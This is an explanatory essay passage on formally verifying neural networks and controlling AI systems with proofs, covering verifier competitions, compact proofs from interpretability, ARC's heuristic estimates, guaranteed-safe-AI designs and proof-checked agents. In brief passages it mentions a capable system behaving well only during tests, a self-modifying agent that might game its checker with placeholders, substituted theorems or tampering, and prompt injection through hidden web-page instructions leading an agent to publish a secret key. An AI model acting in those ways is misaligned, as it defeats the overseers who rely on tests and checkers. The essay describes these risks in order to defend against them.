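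Text raises a further problem, because nobody knows how to define a useful region of inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that if the region is "all texts up to length n", a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a known structure, such as texts that follow a simple grammar.

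The safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small classifier. One of its two networks detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence and several rewordings of it into lists of 30 numbers. The verifier treats each list as a point and checks the classifier on every point in the smallest box that contains them all. The proof therefore covers even points that match no sentence, but it doesn't cover rewordings that fall outside the box. The language model that produces the numbers is not verified.

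### Training networks to be easier to verify

Developers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it. In certified training, the loss depends on both the network's actual output and the worst output that the verifier's bounds allow. Gradient steps then favour weights for which simple bounds are tight.

The small network shows how this can reduce accuracy. Interval bounds placed f between −1 and 2, although its true range is 0 to 1. The simpler network g(x) = ½ · ReLU(x) has the same true range, and interval bounds give it exactly. Training that penalized loose bounds would favour g. But g gives only 0.5 at x = 1, where f gives 1, so if f was the right function, the training would make the network easier to verify but less accurate.

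For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers trained with a recent method of this kind, which combines the interval-bound loss with a loss on deliberately difficult inputs. α,β-CROWN then had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures per network. "Certified accuracy" below is the share of pictures that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier also proves that no allowed change alters the label. Four of the six networks had these results:

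| Pictures and largest change per colour value | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unsettled after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2 out of 255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 out of 255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1 out of 255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

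Networks trained only for accuracy commonly get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. Protection against changes of 2 therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by at least ten percentage points here, and protection against changes of 8 lowers it by nearly 40. The wide network is slightly more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier could certify fewer of its answers. The wide network may still be more robust, because the verifier left so many of its cases unsettled.

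Those unsettled cases alone took more than 16 days of computing time for the wide network. A system that repeated this check after every gradient step would train too slowly to be useful, so it could verify only occasional versions or a much smaller set of properties.

Training a network for verifiability can also make verification much faster. In one ARCH benchmark, two controllers with the same architecture steer a robot around an obstacle. CORA verified the controller with standard training in 412 seconds and the one trained on whole sets of inputs in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach and immrax could verify only the second. Training for verifiability works well when the task is simple enough for a network with tight bounds to perform it.

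Language models may be hard to verify with the common approach of limiting how much a network's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that such limits become very loose over many layers. For example, if each of 12 layers can at most double a difference, the guarantee for the whole network allows the difference to grow 4,096 times. Tight limits also force attention to spread more evenly, and the paper argues that this prevents a model from selecting particular tokens as sharply as it must to carry out an algorithm.

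### Wrong proofs and checkable certificates

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and the competitions do not require tools to support such a report with evidence. The organisers normally discover that a report is false only if another tool finds a counterexample.

This has happened repeatedly. One benchmark in 2025 contained counterexamples that its designers had hidden from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN received credit for counterexamples to all of the benchmark's 50 properties, but CORA had reported 18 of those properties as proved, and NeuralSAT 12. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which had 200 instances, NNV reported 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN found 29 counterexamples, so the two tools contradicted each other on at least 19 instances.

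Rounding differences between machines made it hard to decide which verifiers were right. Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, so they scored the competition twice. When they accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth, NNV's count of wrong answers rose from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20. The count for SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds and is not claimed to be sound, rose from 55 to 437.

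In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If its output missed the specification by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise other tools. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Many verifiers compute with exact real numbers, while the reference program used to judge them rounds.

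Other errors come from bugs. Agate, an early prototype, had 955 answers marked as wrong in 2026, partly because a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and the winner had one, though these counts also include answers with missing counterexamples. A verifier can also give wrong answers because of the software it calls. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the verifier Marabou gave unsound answers on vision transformers. It had passed the problems to Gurobi, a widely used commercial solver, which could report that no solution existed where the organisers expected counterexamples.

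A certificate removes the need to trust all this software. The verifier records its reasoning, and a separate, much simpler program checks it, as in Necula's proof-carrying code. To certify that the small network never exceeds 1.5, the verifier could list two cases and derive a contradiction from the assumption that f is greater than 1.5:

1. If x ≤ 1, then f = x. Adding x ≤ 1 to 1.5 < x gives 1.5 < 1.
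2. If x ≥ 1, then f = x − (x − 1) = 1, which again gives 1.5 < 1.

The checker confirms that the cases cover every x from 0 to 2, that each formula for f follows from the weights, and that the sums are right. It can use exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier no longer matters. Farkas' lemma guarantees that this works in general, because any set of linear inequalities with no solution has a weighted sum that is an obvious contradiction. The certificate only has to list the multipliers in that sum for each case.

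Omri Isac and colleagues described a verifier that produces such proofs in 2022, and several groups have since worked on the idea. The competition's organisers say that requiring a certificate for every claimed proof is a long-term goal. A self-modifying system with a fixed checker would need these certificates, especially if an AI had written its verifier, as happened with Vibecheck.

A certificate must cover every case in the proof, even if there are a million. The checker must also read the weights correctly, and the proof still needs a margin for rounding errors in the running network.

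### Why robustness does not make a model better

A proof covers every input in its region, far more than tests could check. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a small CIFAR picture may go up or down by 1 or stay the same, the region contains up to about 5 × 10¹⁴⁶⁵ pictures, and the proof holds for all of them. But they all look the same to a person. Ten thousand such regions, one around each test picture, still leave out nearly all the new photographs that users will send.

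Robustness is also too weak a property to identify the better of two networks. A network that answers "cat" to everything is robust around every picture, and a verifier can prove this immediately. Properties like those of ACAS Xu rule out particular mistakes, which is valuable in an aircraft, but two networks that satisfy them can still differ greatly in how well they work.

The new specification language could express a direct comparison, for example that the new network gives "cat" a higher score than the old one for every picture near a certain photograph. Proving this would establish an improvement around that photograph, but extending the proof to all pictures would require the missing formula for which pictures show a cat. Most updates also help on some inputs and hurt on others, so a claim that a new version is better is usually about its average performance, and these competitions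 don't test theorems of that kind.

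## Proofs that use an understanding of the trained network

Researchers have proved, for a few small trained networks, how accurate each one is on average over every possible input. Such a proof is closer to a target theorem than a proof of robustness around one photograph. The researchers begin with mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's weights what method it uses, and then use that account to shorten the proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the approach with a task simple enough to check completely.

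### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and one attention head. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. The 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, all count equally. The task therefore has an exact definition of a right answer and a known distribution of inputs, which most tasks lack. They trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

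All of them worked in much the same way. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies the number with the most weight to its output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the input is 20, 50, 51, 3, then 51 gets about 77% of the attention, 50 gets nearly all the rest, and the network outputs 51.

The most direct proof runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. It gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network, but it is very long. A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average, so the network does at least as well on a mixed input as on the worst of certain simpler ones. For example, the largest number in the input 7, 52, 30, 18 is 52, and the last number, 18, matters because the network gives its answer at that position. If the network is right on every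 arrangement of 52 and 7 that ends in 18, and on every arrangement of 52 and 30 that ends in 18, it must also be right on the original input. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers.

Shorter proofs use more of the account. Since attention falls off so steeply, they can lump together all the numbers well below the largest and assume the worst about them. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies and measured each proof's length by the arithmetic it requires:

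| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Lump small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Lump small numbers together, with cruder worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Use a crude error limit for one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

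The networks are equally accurate in every row, and only the proofs differ. Checking fewer inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% comes from taking worst cases separately. Suppose two parts of a network add to the score of the right answer. When the last number is even, the first part adds 0 and the second adds 10, give or take 1. When it is odd, the first adds 10 and the second adds 0, give or take 1. The total is always at least 9, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately gets 0 − 1 = −1, and cannot show that the right answer scores highest. A proof can avoid this by adding the second part's average in each case to the first part before taking the minimum.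 The sum is then 10 in both cases, which leaves only the variation of 1 to subtract.

Better understanding also gave tighter proofs of the same length. Several strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number. This is nearly true of all the networks, and the proved accuracy tended to be higher for those that fit the assumption more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in proved accuracy between networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a network, since a good explanation should yield a short proof and a high bound.

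### Small errors that add up

Every explanation of a network leaves something out. In these networks, the table that determines attention is the product of four matrices. One simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the table, and the next strongest is about 620 times weaker. When Gross and colleagues approximated the whole table by that one pattern, the error was small. But when they approximated the individual matrices to reduce computation, and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof gave no useful guarantee of accuracy.

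Ten thousand errors of size 0.01, each as likely to be positive as negative, typically add up to a total of size about 1. If they all have the same sign, the total has size 100. A proof has to allow for 100 unless it includes a reason why the signs differ, and for the errors left unexplained in a trained network there may be no short reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there often isn't one. Their network had a single layer and none of the ReLU units found in most networks, so errors had few places to build up.

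### Larger models

People had to write each of these proofs by hand for a particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) reports one success after the first paper. In 2025, Wu and others found that a more detailed account of networks trained on group operations, a family of algebra problems, gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. The 2026 paper tries to automate the writing of such proofs. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of shared features. A general recipe then turns the crosscoder into a proof about the model.

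The main test model, TinyStories-Instruct-33M, has 33 million weights and writes simple children's stories. The recipe gives a meaningful bound only within a single block of ReLU-like units. The bound for the whole model is vacuous because errors build up from layer to layer, as they do in ordinary bound propagation.

A large part of the error comes from features that act on the same unit at once. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature supplies only about 30% of a unit's input. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 80% but made its descriptions about 20% less accurate. The trade-off was very similar in the largest TinyStories model (124 million weights) and in the Pythia family of language models, whose sizes span three orders of magnitude. Researchers can therefore train explanations to be easier to use in a proof, much as certified training makes networks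 easier to verify. Both methods reduce accuracy, but the crosscoder penalty makes only the description less accurate and leaves the model unchanged.

Other proofs about trained transformers cover a narrower property over a very large set of inputs. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) describe an algorithm that searches for a proof that a given text "overwhelms" a model, meaning that the output stays the same whatever is added to the text, up to a set length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer that included ReLU units and layer normalization. A proof establishes this for every possible addition up to that length, which no test could do. But a model that ignores its input has usually gone wrong, so the method proves a fault rather than an improvement.

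### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to get past the build-up of errors is to reason about the typical case instead of the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded their project, has worked on this since 2022, when *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu) set out the idea of a heuristic argument. Such an argument derives an estimate from the structure of a problem and presumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a connection between them. The estimate can then change, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone discovers later.

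Take again the network that computes the absolute value of x as a + b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x). Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and we want the average of the squared output, a² + b² + 2ab. The averages of a² and b² are 1/6 each. The averages of a and b are ¼ each, so if we presume that a and b are independent, ab averages 1/16. The estimate is

1/6 + 1/6 + 2 · 1/16 = 11/24, or about 0.46.

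Then someone points out that a and b are never both positive, so the product ab is always 0 and the estimate falls to 1/3, the exact answer. The first estimate was wrong but not absurd, and this one fact about the structure corrected it.

Such estimates would be most valuable for events too rare to find by testing. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by random testing would take about 10¹⁸ samples, whereas about three million are enough to measure the three conditions separately. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻⁶, and an estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of a trillion.

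ARC also wants these estimates to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that they never assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. Suppose a network has 2²⁰ possible inputs (about a million), its structure suggests an average output of 0, and it outputs 1 on each of the 100 inputs we try. Sampling would put the average near 1. A mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because nothing in the structure connects those 100 inputs to the rest. If the network outputs 1 on every input, this estimate is very inaccurate until someone explains why the network does so. ARC accepts this inaccuracy because a highly capable system might recognise tests and behave well only during them.

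Christiano and colleagues left open whether any general procedure can accept all the reasonable arguments of this kind and no spurious ones. Someone could, for example, bias an estimate upwards by pointing out only the connections that raise it. ARC has since adopted a more practical standard, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, at most a constant factor longer than its weights, that lets a mechanistic method estimate the network's average outputs at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time.

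### Tests against sampling

The strongest results so far are for untrained networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied plain layered networks with random weights. Their method starts with the averages and correlations of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate what they become after each layer. Versions that use more computation also track how three or four units vary together, but all versions leave out more complicated relations.

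For networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a certain class of activation functions and sufficiently high precision, the advantage at any fixed depth grows in proportion to the width.

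The method also did well on rare events. With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, its typical error for events with a probability of one in half a million was under 30% of the true probability. Sampling with the same budget gives almost no information about such events. An earlier ARC project, which Jacob Hilton describes in the talk *Low probability estimation*, had also found that estimates from a model's internals beat simple sampling. The team then turned to simpler networks with random weights to develop the theory.

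Depth remains a serious obstacle. In 2026 ARC and the contest platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better methods. The networks in the first phase were 32 layers deep, and AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best entries were mostly refined forms of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, a survey by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes a new mechanistic method whose error was 77% lower than that of one version of ARC's own method, but still about eight times that of a scheme that runs the network on carefully spaced inputs. For the second phase the organisers made the networks wider and half as deep, partly to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

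Training makes the problem much harder, because it gives the weights structure that a presumption of independence doesn't account for. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest of these reads two numbers and has 10 weights. Its choice depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where the slopes a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the plane. In four regions the slopes guarantee the right answer. In the other two they should be equal but differ by about one part in 2,048, so the network's dividing line is slightly tilted. ARC used the angle of the tilt to calculate an error rate of one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The calculation took a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

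A network with 32 weights took far more work, and ARC roughly matched sampling on it. ARC did not succeed on a network with 432 weights, and would regard success there as a major breakthrough. A model with 70 billion weights is about 160 million times as large as that network.

### Whether a short explanation exists

The case for this approach rests on comparing proofs about the same network. Using an account of how the network finds the largest number cut the operations required from 141 trillion to 34 million, without a faster computer or a better general-purpose verifier. If large models also work by methods that someone can find and describe, proofs about them could shrink by even larger factors.

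A trained network may not have a short explanation. If it has memorised 10,000 unrelated telephone numbers, no explanation can be much shorter than the list, though a proof can still check each number in turn. Proofs are harder when thousands of weights each contribute a little to everything the network does. In the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out what five of the 16 hidden units do, but the same analysis failed for most of the other 11 because their connections are dense. ARC built a network by hand that does the task with 99% accuracy, against 95.3% for the trained one, but still could not explain the trained one. For a system that modifies itself by proof, replacing learned weights with a program like the hand-built network might be easier to justify than adjusting them, at least for tasks this simple.

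ARC's answer is that an explanation may be as long as the network, and too long or unclear for a person to read, provided that an algorithm can use it. This answer rests on ARC's belief that there is some structural reason whenever a network behaves in a way that simple estimates would not predict. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher discusses how to find and express such structure and admits that "we don't have a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully ...".

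Even if an explanation exists, the finished weights may not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from the code than from running it. Weights could in principle hide an algorithm in the same way. ARC therefore plans to follow the training process and record each piece of structure as it forms. Necula's suppliers had a similar advantage, since they could write a proof about a program while they still knew how they had built it.

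### Comparing the weights before and after an update

A compact proof has two parts, and only the second depends on the network's particular weights. Gross and colleagues first prove that a certain calculation never overstates the accuracy of any network with a given design. They then run the calculation on one network. After a gradient step, a system would only have to repeat the calculation, whose 34 million operations take an ordinary computer a fraction of a second.

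Proving an improvement, though, requires a lower limit on the new accuracy that exceeds an upper limit on the old. Suppose a step raises accuracy from 99.92% to 99.95%. The shorter proof would show only that the new network gets at least about 95% right, which doesn't show that it beats the old one. Only the proof that runs every input could do that. Early in training, the shorter proof might be enough. If the old network is shown to fail on 40% of inputs, a proof that the new one gets at least 95% right shows a large gain. But if the step makes the network solve the task by a different method, the shorter proof may give a lower limit near zero, and the system would reject a good update until someone had worked out an explanation of the new method. A direct proof about the difference between two similar networks might avoid some of this, because errors common to both could cancel, but Gross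 and colleagues bound each network separately.

Heuristic estimates are better suited to small changes. Wu and colleagues' estimate is a formula in the weights, so calculus gives the effect of a slight change in any weight. They used this to train one small network to imitate another without running either on any examples. The method worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates are reliable only for random weights and each training step makes the weights less random. In its announcement of the contest, ARC says it hopes to adapt the estimates with each training step, which would amount to repeatedly comparing the old and new weights.

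Such a comparison would still not be a target theorem, and a Gödel machine could use it only as evidence, like a test result. ARC's scheme also lets the program that tracks the training assert facts that the estimator cannot verify. ARC considers this acceptable because that program observes the training directly and needs to be right only on average over training runs. A system that writes its own updates might also write the explanations, and a checker that accepted them without verification would be relying on the system it was meant to check.

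## Keeping the proofs outside the weights

A checker that examines only a model's output doesn't need an explanation of the model's weights. Suppose a language model writes the array-reading program from the discussion of proof-carrying code, together with its proof. The checker treats the program and proof the same way whether a person, a small network or a network with a trillion weights wrote them. Some researchers argue that people could use this approach to control very capable AI systems without ever proving anything about a large network.

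### A checker between the model and the world

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes letting AI write both the code and the proof, but never the proof checker, and keeping the specification under human control. The checker can be short. One for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. A valid proof is valid even if a hostile system wrote it, so nobody has to determine the system's goals first. The paper also proposes enforcing the rule in hardware. Graphics processors would not run a program without a proof of safety, and drones and DNA synthesizers would have similar locks.

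They expect that the powerful systems people deploy in this way will generally not be neural networks. Networks learn well because gradients show how to improve them, but after training, ordinary code could in principle do the same job. Another AI would therefore extract what the network had learned and rewrite it as code with a proof. In a toy example from Tegmark's talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool converted a network's method for adding numbers into Python code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the method adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Unlike addition, most of what a language model has learned is hard to specify.

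*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs, in which the network can stay in place. A guaranteed safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least bounds the probability of failure.

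Suppose an AI controls a water heater. In the world model, the water warms by 1 to 3 degrees a minute while the heater is on, and under the specification it must never exceed 90°C. The water is at 60°C, and the AI proposes ten minutes of heating. The verifier doesn't use the AI's weights to check this plan, only the highest temperature the water could reach. That is 60 + 10 × 3 = 90°C, so the verifier approves the plan. It would reject eleven minutes because the water could reach 93°C, even if the water usually warms by 2 degrees a minute and would reach only 82°C.

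Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Weakest version | An intermediate version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few limited properties | Everything that humans might want, in every context |
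| Verifier | No measurable guarantee | An automated search for failures that also looks inside the system | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

The guarantee depends on the world model's accuracy. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps. The plan will then be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million and each step takes one second, this lower bound is about 92% after a day. If ε is one in a thousand, the bound is about 37% after 1,000 steps. Someone has to estimate ε, because the proof does not provide it.

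Tegmark and Omohundro argue that proof is nevertheless the only route to guaranteed control. They rely on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems and says that anything true in every situation the axioms allow can be proved from them. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a capable, malicious AI may find. This is right for a fully described computer with finitely many states, though the proof might have to cover more cases than anyone could check. The argument is less convincing for the physical world, where a violation the axioms allow may still be physically impossible. If the heater's designers had given no upper limit on how fast the water warms, no plan to switch the heater on could be proved safe, even though five minutes of heating might be.

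### Modelling people, cells and machines

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because people then have to be convinced that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's related worry that a safety proof based on today's physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories.

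New physics is probably the smaller danger. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we have good reason to trust current theories in the conditions where AI systems operate. They concede that even a perfect theory of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to measure. A proof about a machine's design also does not show that the physical machine matches the design.

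The usual reply is that a world model can be true without being exact. Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), gives the example of a model that specifies only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This model can support a proof without predicting the temperature. The water heater model works the same way. It is true as long as the water never warms by more than 3 degrees a minute, and engineers can measure the warming rate and leave a margin.

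Allowing a safe margin for human behaviour may make it impossible to prove that any output meets the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of ways in which a person might behave and checking the specification against each one. Suppose an AI drafts messages, and the specification is that no reader will come to harm by acting on them. No message passes if the set includes every reaction a reader could have, but a narrower set might omit a reaction that a persuasive message produces. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology, and so far nobody has shown how.

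The dispute over DNA synthesis shows how much a proposal may have to be narrowed before a proof is feasible. Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean a proof that the DNA is safe for humans, and said such a proof would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had meant a list of permitted sequences, which a biosafety board might draw up. Checking a sequence against the list is simple, and the remaining engineering problem is to stop anyone from bypassing the check. But the board has to judge without a proof which sequences are harmful, and nobody can make a new sequence until the board approves it.

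Some critics also think the approach promises a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British programme in this field, replies that the specification can limit the probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good argument for writing world models, but explicit assumptions can still be false. The group also argues that if an AI is capable enough to carry out dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI might rely on a learned model that no one can audit. The AI also needs to predict only whether its own plan will work, while the verifier has to rule out every kind of harm in the specification.

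In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because Dalrymple and colleagues' paper was less than a year old, and pointed to projects that would test the idea.

### Safeguarded AI

Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped governments and companies would then agree to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", which check each output before it can affect the world.

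The programme has since changed course twice. In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained that Dalrymple had stopped selecting a team to train specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. The programme moved the £18 million it had set aside for the team to an open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. It later cancelled a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity instead. One reason, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, was that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

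Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. ARIA has given £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

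The change moves the work to an area where both sides expect proofs to be useful. It doesn't settle the argument with the critics, because ARIA did not say that physical systems had proved too hard to model. Ammann cites an earlier US programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, among them a manned helicopter. People can often write down a specification for software, and ARIA (2026), in its call for cybersecurity projects, says that formal methods produce a proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification.

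### Agents that extend their own tools

The scaffold, the software around a language model, is a natural place for such proofs. It consists of the ordinary code, prompts and tools that turn the model's text into actions, and it can change while the weights stay fixed. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold from Amazon that is written in Lean and that AI agents can extend. Lean is a programming language whose checker also verifies mathematical proofs.

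If an agent keeps repeating the same steps, it can write them as a Lean program, such as one that counts the unfinished items in a folder of code. The next time the agent starts, the program becomes one of its tools. L3M uses tokens, pieces of data that represent permissions, to control what the program can do. Any operation that reads a file or contacts a website needs the matching token. The program's type, the formal description that Lean checks, lists the kinds of access the program may use. An agent that may contact only one website therefore cannot write a tool that contacts another.

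Eisenach and colleagues proved theorems about several of these checks, and they state what each one leaves open:

| What they proved | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|
| A file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders | The proof covers the text of the path, and a separate check at run time catches links that lead elsewhere |
| An agent cannot start another agent with more permissions than its own | The limit on permissions that someone grants later is looser |
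| A program that an agent adds uses only approved functions | The proof covers only functions the program names directly |
| A group of agents cannot spend more than its first agent's budget | The proof covers one round of lending between agents |
| Under default settings, an action always gets a review if it is irreversible and no token limits its reach | The reviewer may make the wrong decision |
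| Undoing an edit restores the file's old contents | The storage system must return what it stored |

All of this also depends on software that Eisenach and colleagues trust without proof, including Lean's checker and compiler, six small C files, the Linux kernel and the model provider's interface. They have no theorem about a whole session, but argue informally that the separate checks work together.

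The design assumes that an attacker may take full control of the model, for example through instructions hidden in a web page. The attacker can then do anything the agent has permission to do. If the agent can read a secret key and publish files, the attacker can make it publish the key. The theorems do not guarantee that an action is wise or that code the agent writes is correct.

L3M comes close to proof-carrying self-modification with a fixed checker. Its agents extend their own software with new tools, but the code has to satisfy only a safety property, and nobody has to prove that a tool is worth having.

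### Agents that rewrite how they find proofs

*Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can rewrite much more of itself. The agent tries to prove mathematical theorems in Lean, and it can change its prompts, its tools, its proof search and even the procedure it uses to change itself. A small fixed program, which the agent may not edit, determines whether it has succeeded.

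This program ignores the agent's reports. It combines the original problem with the proof the agent returns and runs Lean on the result. It rejects submissions that contain `sorry`, a placeholder Lean accepts where a proof is missing, or commands that would let the agent substitute an easier theorem. It also runs the agent's code in separate processes and checks its own files for tampering.

The first version of the agent attempted each problem once. Over 15 generations, the system kept the agents that passed a basic test and favoured those that solved more practice problems, which became harder over time. On 244 competition-style problems not used for selection, the first version solved 12.7% (31 problems) and the best later one solved 45.1% (110). When Li and colleagues kept the practice problems the same throughout, the better of the two agents they tested solved 32.0% (78).

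These proofs are about mathematics. If the problem statement is right and Lean and the fixed program work properly, each solved problem has a proof. But nobody proved that any rewrite improved the agent, and some did not. One high-scoring agent from the ninth generation solved 11.9% of the 244 problems, slightly fewer than the original agent. The best evolved agent also scored well below Goedel-Architect, a system with a human-designed method, for which Li and colleagues report 99.2% on the same test.

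### What stronger provers change

AI systems have become much better at finding proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that one from OpenAI proved 56.5% of Metamath's theorems in 2020, and that one from Meta proved 82.6% in 2022. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The papers construct spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the main result has a proof in Lean.

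Finding a proof is much less of a bottleneck when the statement to be proved is exact. AI could do much of the kind of labour that went into verifying systems like the seL4 kernel. Proof checkers can also help train better programmers. Dalrymple told ARIA that a checker is harder for an AI to fool than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

A better prover cannot shorten a proof beyond the shortest one that exists, and for some true properties of neural networks even the shortest proof is probably far too long. A better prover also can't tell whether a specification matches what people meant. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a strong prover will quickly prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.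 That condition is easy to add, but nobody knows the full list of conditions for "a helpful answer".

AI can help find such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that it could propose specifications, criticise them and look for cases in which two candidates differ. The two sorting specifications, for example, differ on an empty output for the input 3, 1. Someone still has to decide which specification is right. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to review carefully.

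### When the model inside is retrained

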